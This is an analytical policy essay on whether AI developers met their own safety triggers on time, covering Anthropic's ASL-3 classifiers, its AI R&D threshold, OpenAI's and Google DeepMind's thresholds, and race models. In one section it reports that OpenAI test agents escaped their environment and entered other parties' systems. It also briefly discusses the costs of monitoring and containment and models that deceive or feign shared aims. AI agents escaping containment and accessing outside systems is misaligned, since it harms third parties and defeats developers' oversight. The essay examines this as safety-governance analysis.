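When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. It activated them on 22 May, the day it released Claude Opus 4. Classifiers blocked help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model weights. For example, some kinds of access required two people's approval, and limits on outgoing data would slow anyone trying to steal the weights.

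Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, though it had not shown that it was. It later called this position the zone of ambiguity. It was on time by its own trigger, and perhaps early. The public warning came only 87 days before the safeguards had to work, but Anthropic had a head start, since it had published its research on classifiers in January.

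Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet. Eight days before activating ASL-3, it changed its policy so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the systems that held the model weights. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the change, but a company that can narrow a standard shortly before it falls due can meet the deadline without meeting the original standard.

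The classifiers may still have come too late to be most useful, because the public could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet without them for those 87 days. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, an overhead of 23.7% would have cost about $56 million over that period. To justify that cost, switching the classifiers on in February would have had to cut the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by about 0.56 percentage points. Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safe enough without them. Nobody outside the company has the evidence to tell whether the chance of such a catastrophe was above or below 0.56%.

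OpenAI acted in almost the same way. On 25 February 2025 it said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats. In April it released the model o3 with a monitor that blocked risky biological requests. In June it warned that coming models would probably reach the High level, and on 17 July it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as its first High model for biology. It had no definitive proof that the system could help a novice do severe harm, and called the decision a precaution. Fuller safeguards were active at launch.

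OpenAI was therefore on time for the model it named. But o3 may already have crossed the line, since it scored about 44% on the virology test on which experts averaged 22%. If it had, the full safeguards were three months late. A test of knowledge is weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory with o3's help, and OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" help is too vague to show whether o3 reached it.

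### Early warnings at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds so that a model reaches them before it is dangerous enough to meet the full threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for hacking in spring 2025. Google DeepMind thought a revised model might reach the full threshold within months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the company added safeguards as a precaution. Gemini 3 Pro set off the hacking alert again in November, but still did not reach the full threshold.

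If safeguards take a long time to build, alerts have to come well before a threshold is crossed, so repeated alerts with no crossing are not necessarily false alarms. Google DeepMind's approach gives its engineers more time to build safeguards than a trigger tied to a release would.

Google promised to speed up the extra work on safeguards but published no deadline for finishing it, so nobody can judge whether the work was late. Outsiders also learned about the first alert only after the model was available to the public. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later.

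### A gap in Anthropic's classifiers

A safeguard can also fail after a company has adopted it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low".

ASL-3 had been in force for less than 15 months at that point. If the whole gap fell within that period, protection was incomplete for about three-quarters of it. Anthropic met the original deadline, but it had promised working classifiers, so by its own trigger it was late in protecting whatever the gap left uncovered.

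The harm from the gap depends on its size and on whether attackers knew about it. Suppose the classifiers would normally prevent $50 million of harm a year. If the gap covered 1% of requests and attackers didn't know about it, the expected harm over eleven months would have been about $0.5 million. If attackers had found it and sent all their requests through it, the harm would have been close to $46 million. Repairing a gap is usually much cheaper than building the classifiers, so this repair was probably worth its cost long before it was made.

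No capability threshold would have caught this, because capability tests measure the model, not its safeguards. A second trigger could catch it through daily tests in which staff send a set of forbidden requests through every product. If a product answered any of them, the company would have to fix the fault or switch off that product within, say, 24 hours.

The public knows about the gap only because Anthropic disclosed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for revealing alarming things that it did not have to. Other developers may have had similar failures without finding or reporting them, so their records may look better than Anthropic's only because they published less.

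### April 2026: one threshold and two hackers

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its next models might reach the High level for hacking, and it first treated a model as High in February 2026. When GPT-5.5 also met the threshold in April, OpenAI applied stricter filters to hacking requests, monitored accounts, and gave vetted defenders wider access. The safeguards were in place at release, as the policy required.

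Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and completed the full attack in the British test three times as often. But Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold for it to meet.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did, and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said that its scaling policy had not required any of these steps.

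The company without a trigger put the tighter restriction on the more dangerous model. The restriction was probably worth its cost from the first day, because even a tenth of the harm that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimated for public access to such a model would be large compared with a few months of lost sales.

A written trigger could still have helped in April by letting other developers and the public know what level of hacking ability called for a restricted release. It would have helped even more with the decision to lift the restriction. By November, according to Zinner, Anthropic's newest released model was Mythos 5.2. The company may have had good reasons to think its safeguards and the world's defences had improved enough, but its scaling policy contained no hacking threshold that anyone could use to check that decision.

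### How Anthropic's research reached the threshold

The best-documented case is Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was small and coarse, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

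METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers a report in which Anthropic's models already scored close to the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Better tests were hard to find, so Anthropic had to rely more on surveys and on trends across models.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The report revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

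The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought it would have been more informative to call this roughly two than less than two.

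METR was right about the wording. Readers of the public report learned which side of the threshold Anthropic placed itself on, but had no way to know that Anthropic's own staff thought it could plausibly be on the other side.

### Was the threshold already met in July?

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than anyone can measure. In its own analysis of Anthropic's capability index, METR found that scores had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Waiting for clear proof that the rate had more than doubled could have taken many months.

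Because this measure is so imprecise, the company needs to decide in advance how sure it must be that the trigger has been reached before it acts. Under the cost-loss rule, even a modest chance would justify an outside review, though perhaps not a long halt to development.

In its review of the August report, METR agreed that models available by 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. On that view, Anthropic had no crossing to declare in July, at least from what it had observed.

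A fuller study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November, the same day as the review. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure.

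Even an exact doubling of the rate of progress would not necessarily have met Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's policy requires the rate to be double both the fastest earlier rate and the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect. Suppose the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by only 1.67. This calculation is crude, but it helps explain how METR could find that progress had doubled while many researchers doubted that the threshold had been crossed.

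Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy differently, concluding from it and the November study that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The policy partly supports her, because an expected doubling also counts. Anthropic's private estimate was already just below 2 in August, so it had good reason to expect a doubling from its next models unless it thought the speed-up would stall.

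If the threshold was met by 15 July, Anthropic declared it met 118 days late. If a reasonable forecast would have met it by the August report, the delay was 88 days. Some delay seems likely, but outsiders would need Anthropic's forecasts from that summer to be sure. At the current pace, four months is long enough for the length of the tasks AI can complete to roughly double.

### Three filings in 15 days

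Anthropic announced the crossing in documents for investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after one had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Eight days later, on 10 November, Anthropic had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The new version dropped the sentence saying Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

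The share sale may have done more than the safety policy to prompt these statements. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a document, and they could claim far more than California's fines for breaking a safety framework.

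A risk warning in a company filing is an odd way to learn that a safety trigger has been reached. Companies that stay private don't have to make such a filing, and lawyers write the warnings to protect the company from claims. The warnings don't have to give details, and the filing of 10 November left out which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when.

### What changed after the determination

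Reaching the threshold was certain to trigger only one measure, outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and Anthropic had started this early. METR had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic had also finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, one of the measures it planned for this threshold. In February it had only "moderate confidence" that it could build such a system. It compared the finished system with bounty programmes that had paid outsiders to find weaknesses between April and September.

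So even if the declaration was late, it probably delayed little that the policy firmly required. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, but it is also because the policy required so little. In the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Its planned framework on the pace of AI development was due more than two months after the determination.

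Anthropic then went much further than an outside review. On 30 November, it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

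It isn't clear that the trigger caused Anthropic's actions. The policy did not require either of them, and Amodei presents them as voluntary first steps towards the law he proposes. He had already called for slower development in September, before the determination. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. Amodei's views or this criticism could have been enough to prompt the actions without a written threshold.

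Six weeks is useful but short. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows by about 30% in that time. Anthropic could finish software safeguards or run more tests, but it could not build the isolated facility, which takes a year. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to cost much. A developer that decides not to use a measure because of the cost of delay should check whether it has overestimated that cost.

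### Did OpenAI turn down containment before July?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and entered other parties' computer systems. OpenAI later tightened its containment with automated monitors and its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity. As far as is publicly known, no written trigger had required it to adopt these measures before the incident.

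There is no public record of whether OpenAI had considered similar monitoring earlier and found it too expensive. This matters because a company that worked out the cost and waited for it to fall made a very different decision from one that never considered the danger, even if both acted after an incident.

The published overhead of about 20% illustrates how a company might have made such a decision. Suppose it spends $500 million a year on computing to train and test its agents. Monitoring all of it would cost $100 million a year. If an escape would do $1 billion of harm and monitoring would prevent it, monitoring breaks even at a 10% chance of an escape each year. A company that put the chance at 5% could reasonably decide not to monitor, then change its mind after an incident raised its estimate to 30%.

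But OpenAI could have monitored only its riskiest work. If tests of hacking ability used a tenth of the computing, monitoring them would cost $10 million and break even at a 1% chance. This is mostly a running cost, so OpenAI would have gained nothing by waiting for a lower price. This narrower monitoring was probably worth having before the incident, unless the monitors were far more expensive or less reliable before July. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing which options it considered, when it considered them, and what it estimated they would cost.

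### Retroactive commitments

All these verdicts depend on what companies chose to write down. A proposal for retroactive if-then commitments sets a stricter standard by asking developers to act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. It argues that a careful developer in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims, and that models have since done these things or come close. It concludes that developers should pause until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards and companies have put them in place.

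The proposal addresses a real problem: people get used to each new ability, so a company that writes its threshold just after a model has passed some milestone will tend to set it above that milestone. An imagined promise from 2020 doesn't shift as models improve. The proposal's supporters also argue that a borderline result should count as reaching the threshold, since the purpose is to stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

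By this standard, every leading developer is late. But the promise is imagined, and someone writing it today knows what models went on to do and can choose conditions that they have already met. Someone writing it in 2020 might have chosen narrower conditions, or required that the deception cause harm outside a test, and could not have known what the safeguards would cost. A pause that lasts until researchers agree might also never end, since they disagree about which safeguards would be enough.

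A fairer version would use promises that companies made and later dropped. For example, an outside reviewer could apply Anthropic's old threshold for automating entry-level research to today's internal models and publish the result, including which safeguards would have been due and when. This would show what difference dropping the threshold made, though not that dropping it was a mistake.

### What outsiders cannot see

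Outsiders usually learn about a model when the developer releases it, by which time the developer's staff may have used it for months. Knowing the date a model became available to most employees would help a great deal. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR these dates, which let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is much harder to see in the public models alone. Unreleased models matter most to a threshold for automated research, but the fewest outsiders can examine them.

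METR worked only from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, who as Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide whether a threshold has been met, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sound, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence, and METR itself has considerable doubt about them.

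Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But the public might never learn of a review that a company had vetoed, so the published ones could give too favourable a picture. METR expects future reviews to have different terms.

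Costs are even harder to find than dates. OpenAI has published the overhead of its monitoring, and Anthropic the overhead of its classifiers, but the companies had already built these measures. No developer is publicly known to keep a list of measures it rejected as too expensive, check their costs regularly and reconsider them when the costs fall, though some may do so privately. Without such a list, a company can meet every deadline in its policy and not notice that a measure it once rejected has become worth adopting.

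## Does committing in advance work, especially when competitors do not follow?

A company that sets its own trigger can also change it. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its most expensive promises before it had to act on any of them. Some people thought it had broken its word, while others thought the correction was overdue. Knowing what a promise can achieve that an ordinary plan can't helps in judging between these views.

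### Why promise anything?

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard answer in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But everybody knows that once the houses are there, protecting them will be worth the money, so people build and the government pays. The government's plan was time-inconsistent, meaning that the best policy to announce was no longer the best policy to carry out once the houses were built, even though nothing unexpected had happened.

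An AI company can end up in the same position. Suppose the isolated facility costs $100 million and would prevent $200 million of harm, $20 million of which would fall on the company. Customers and staff care about security, and if they believe the company will build the facility when its trigger fires, their extra business and loyalty are worth $90 million to the company beforehand. Ignoring discounting, the company gains $10 million by promising to build and then building. But when the trigger fires, it already has the $90 million, and building would cost $100 million to avoid $20 million of harm to itself, so it would rather break its promise. If customers and staff foresee this, they withhold the extra business and loyalty, and the company doesn't build the facility, even though the harm prevented would be twice the cost.

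The company can solve this by making its promise expensive to break. If it deposits $85 million with a third party and loses the money unless it builds, building costs a net $80 million and not building costs $85 million, so it builds. California's fine of at most $1 million would offset very little of that $80 million. Loss of reputation might offset the rest, if outsiders can tell that the company broke its promise.

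Amodei describes how Anthropic tries to make safety practices a competitive advantage. When recruits join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that this draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and that Anthropic's best practices are far from good enough to justify this.

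Setting a trigger in advance can also help protect people from believing what suits them. When a model is finished and customers are waiting, staff have a strong reason to decide that a borderline test result doesn't count as dangerous. They have less reason to bias the decision if they settle the threshold and the standard of proof a year earlier, before anyone knows how the model will score. This only helps if the threshold is precise, because a vague one still leaves staff to decide what counts as dangerous once the model is finished, when they are most tempted to call it safe.

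### Targets that worked and targets that did not

A public promise can also motivate a company's own staff. Anthropic hoped its policy would make staff treat important safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and it counts its classifiers for blocking weapons requests as a success. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work to rewrite the policy, thinks the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without a policy like this.

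Inventing the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into every product and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies that sold the models to apply the same rules. These people reported to different managers and had other priorities. A public goal, with a senior officer responsible for it, gave them all a reason to cooperate. Still, Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth all the attention it got.

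The security standard had more mixed results, partly because staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the model weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't, and he believes Anthropic could probably have met the easier version without one of its main projects, limiting the data that leaves its systems. He also worries that concentrating on a few ways to protect the weights drew effort away from duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. A company can therefore comply with a standard and end up less secure than if it had chosen for itself how to spend the money.

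For later models, most people took the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had produced the classifiers disappeared. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't take effect.

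Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable. That is plausible, but his evidence is a handful of targets at one company, and he was defending a change he had led. The classifiers were achievable, but they were also the nearest and most clearly defined target, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered. No one knew in 2023 that the classifiers would work, so a company that promises only what it is sure it can do might have left them out.

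The bigger problem is that an achievable goal may not contain the danger. A company can keep its promise to build protection against criminals on schedule and still be exposed if its model needs protection against the best state hackers.

However, a rigid commitment may do less harm than critics fear if it is simple. In the paper on safety compute, Gan considers a regulator that must set the shares of a laboratory's computing power before anyone knows how productive safety research is. In the cases tested, committing early to constant shares did only slightly worse than choosing them once that was known, except when the safety work also made models more capable.

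### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

According to GovAI, Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". In February it removed this language, and with it the implied promise to pause. It set out safeguards for only one level beyond its current models, where it had previously covered two. It turned the protection of model weights against state-level thieves into a recommendation to the whole industry. It also dropped its threshold for automating entry-level research, along with the duty to explain how it had made the risks acceptable when it reached that threshold.

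Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, a roadmap of public goals, and a promise to try to match competitors' better safeguards. GovAI points out that under the old policy Anthropic started from strong protection and could weaken it if rivals did not match it, whereas now it starts from weaker protection and strengthens it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

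Anthropic gave three main reasons: its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, governments had acted slowly, and it could not meet the highest requirements alone. Karnofsky adds that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, for what he thought would be little public benefit. He therefore felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but his account is good evidence that a trigger with very severe consequences can distort the measurement it depends on.

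Critics of the revision argue that a promise to pause is not a commitment if the company that made it can delete it. On this view, a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another said people had relied on the policy when making career decisions. Critics also pointed out that the people running the company stood to gain financially from its growth. They questioned the idea that a careful company must keep up with careless ones, since it is hard to call a company careful if it moves as fast as its most careless rival.

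Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of having bound itself. But he says he always expected the first version to change a lot, and that his earlier writing had allowed for escape clauses and aimed at regulation rather than a voluntary pause by one company. He began pushing for the revision in February 2025, so in practice Anthropic could not change its policy whenever it liked. He would rather people asked whether a change was good than assumed that any loosening was wrong. He thinks waiting until a threshold was reached would have sent other companies a worse signal. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but doesn't trust himself to define them well enough in advance.

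A year of argument inside the company makes careless changes harder, but it doesn't help employees or customers who relied on the old promise, because they had no vote.

GovAI's reaction to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause was rather negative at first but became more positive. It compares three things Anthropic could have done: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. It prefers the third. GovAI already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so it thinks less was lost than some critics do. But it expects the change to make the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely, and fears that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will loosen theirs too without adding the extra transparency. It also thinks Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for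 its safety goals.

Kydland and Prescott's idea helps divide the revision into two parts. A company that changes its plan because it has learned something is behaving sensibly. If it changes the plan only because the measures it promised are now due, it is doing what a sceptic would have predicted at the start. Anthropic's discovery that its tests were so ambiguous was mostly new information. Its inability to stop state hackers on its own was not, because Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the original policy that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible without help. It had hoped that governments would be helping by then.

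Less than nine months after the revision, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the old policy, a similar finding would have required it to have protection against state-backed thieves or to pause. The old wording probably would not have produced a pause lasting years. Anthropic would more likely have used the escape clause or taken longer to decide that it had met the threshold.

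### Met, denied or rewritten?

A company whose trigger has fired can adopt the promised safety measure, deny that the trigger has fired, or rewrite the trigger. If the company cares only about cost, it will choose the cheapest option. Suppose a false denial has a 30% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $2 billion, so denial has an expected cost of $600 million. Rewriting the trigger openly would cost $300 million in lost trust. The company would then adopt any measure that costs less than $300 million and otherwise rewrite the trigger. If a vaguer threshold cut the chance of exposure to 10%, the expected cost of denial would fall to $200 million, and the company would deny that the trigger had fired whenever the measure cost more than that.

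The numbers are invented, but the record looks broadly similar. Anthropic adopted its classifiers on time, narrowed its security standard eight days before it was due, and rewrote the requirements it could not meet. OpenAI said its framework had to change shortly before naming its first model at the Critical level for hacking. No public case proves that a developer denied reaching a threshold it knew it had reached. But in August, Anthropic's private estimate was just below the factor of two that would have met its threshold, even though the only certain consequence of meeting it was an outside review. So when nobody can measure the indicator precisely, a mild consequence doesn't guarantee that a developer will promptly declare that it has reached a threshold.

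Outside evaluators make it harder for a company to deny that a trigger has been met, but that alone may only lead the company to rewrite its triggers sooner. To get the measure adopted, somebody has to make the measure less burdensome or the triggers harder to rewrite. A rule that any loosening takes effect a year after the company publishes it would make rewriting harder. If Anthropic had adopted such a rule in 2023, the old policy would still have applied in November 2026. A company could repeal that rule too, unless it needed somebody else's consent.

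### How rivals change the best date

Competition affects the break-even test mainly through the cost of delay. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and delays a release by three months. If rivals carry on without it, the company loses $500 million of sales. If rivals adopt it too, most customers wait and the company loses only $50 million. At a discount rate of 10%, the measure must prevent $60 million of harm a year to be worth adopting alone, but only $15 million if everyone adopts it. If the harm it would prevent grows by 60% a year, joint adoption becomes worthwhile almost three years before adopting alone does.

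A company could write two thresholds into its trigger, adopting the measure at $15 million if its main rivals had agreed to do the same, and at $60 million whatever they did. This is more informative than making a single promise and dropping it when nobody follows.

Rivals can also reduce the benefit of a safety measure. A filter that stops one company's model from helping attackers prevents little harm if they can use a rival's equally capable model instead. Each company may be right to say this about its own model, but if five companies offer the same dangerous help, together they are responsible for all of the harm. A company that counts only the harm it can prevent alone will wait too long to act whenever its decision affects what the others do.

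Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents the most pessimistic model. Two players, with the United States and China in mind, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it is worth V, of which the loser gets a share S. If it is unsafe, each player suffers a loss of D, whoever deployed it. The payoffs are

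leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys when leading is better than following. The term for catastrophe is the same in both lines and cancels, so the player deploys once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion, and the loser gets nothing. Each player would deploy once the AI was worth $125 billion. But deployment would break even only at $2.6 trillion if the player's own expected loss from a catastrophe were included, and at $5.1 trillion if both players' losses were. Tan calls the range between $125 billion and $2.6 trillion the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a catastrophe would raise the upper end to $5.1 trillion, but the players would still deploy at $125 billion.

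This gets worse when a player believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first seems to avoid $1 trillion of expected loss. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even an AI worth nothing. Anthropic makes the same kind of argument when it says that stopping would let less responsible developers take the lead. The argument may be correct, but both players can believe they are the more careful one, and at most one of them can be right.

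The result depends on what happens to a player who waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting prevents nothing. Tan also assumes that more time for safety research makes the AI safer, so both players could gain by waiting together, but the equilibrium condition doesn't compare deploying with both waiting. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose whether to race, and mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

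*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises another model, by Fudenberg and Koh, with a less bleak result. Two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. They can race for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Holding back is harder when capabilities are hidden, which is a reason to let outsiders see unreleased models. The paper also summarises work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

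Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, but there is a little evidence against this. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, the escape of OpenAI's agents and how much faster AI was advancing. Anthropic then delayed its next model, though only briefly, and the escape may not have been the deciding reason.

Tan proposes two remedies that would change the payoffs. The first is a deposit that a developer pays before deployment and loses if it deploys without a safety certificate. In Tan's formula, the deposit must be twice D, or $20 trillion in the example, but the developer loses it only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If the developer lost it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's text describes, $4 trillion would be enough. Either sum is far more than any company could pay, and Tan treats the result as a direction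 for policy, not a target. The second remedy is to share the winnings. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 49% of them.

### How much time does a lead buy?

A leading company can wait until its rivals catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether that is enough time to keep two commitments at once: a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a limit on how late each new level of capability may arrive. Gan sets the limit on delay at 12 months because a rival might need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

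In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. Safety knowledge therefore has to cut the danger by a factor of about 57, which is 5.8 halvings. This takes at least 17.2 months, even if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research. Development normally takes 18 months and may take up to 30, so the laboratory can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

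With a lead of three months, the same calculation gives 82%. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a single company can promise much less than a country with a year's lead. Both percentages are minimums, because they leave no computing power for development.

Gan's main proposal is to do the safety research first and then repeat the normal development path. Since computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its old path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the services they would have received over five years, including everything in the first two. If safety research is as productive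 as the scenario assumes, customers could lose as little as 4.1%, with only 7.5 months of research at the start. A company with a three-month lead would be overtaken even with this shorter delay.

The company could still take computing power for safety from its customers instead of from research. In Gan's paper on safety compute, this doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, so the company loses sales but doesn't fall behind its competitors. In the baseline scenario, the resulting risk is within one percentage point of the risk under the best tested plan that also slows research. However, Gan reports that one frontier laboratory spent at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than paying customers. At that level, slowing research becomes the cheaper way to free up computing power for safety, but it is also the option a company in a race will least want to choose.

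A promise to give safety a fixed share of computing power is easy to state but can still fail. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to the safety of superintelligent AI over four years. According to Tan, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned.

All of Gan's risk figures come from one group's judgements about the future, and Gan treats the rival only as a deadline. The papers are more useful for understanding how a company's lead limits what it can promise than for predicting the chance of disaster.

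Competition does not always reduce spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agents whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each business pays for its own chatbot's mistakes, so a safer chatbot is a competitive advantage, and the businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little because its customers keep part of the benefit. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where most victims are not customers of the supplier or the businesses. A developer can probably rely on competition to limit everyday errors, but not the dangers for which it sets triggers.

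### Escape clauses

An escape clause releases a company from its promise when competitors don't match it. Under one that METR suggested in 2023, a developer could continue development if it thought the danger from others was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to reduce that danger, including pressing hard for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own development was no longer safe.

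Anthropic's first version, as GovAI describes it, was narrower and applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make a serious effort to persuade the American government to act. Few situations would have met the emergency test, but in a close race some competitor is nearly always about to pass the next threshold.

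A clause like the second one can accidentally release a whole industry from its commitments, even if every company follows its own policy. Suppose three companies have the same clause, and a rumour spreads that one of them is about to train a dangerous model without safeguards. A second company uses its clause and prepares to go ahead. The third then has a reason to do the same, and so does the first, which had no such plan until it saw the others moving. Karnofsky notes that it is hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards, or the abilities of models they have not released, so companies would often have to decide on poor evidence.

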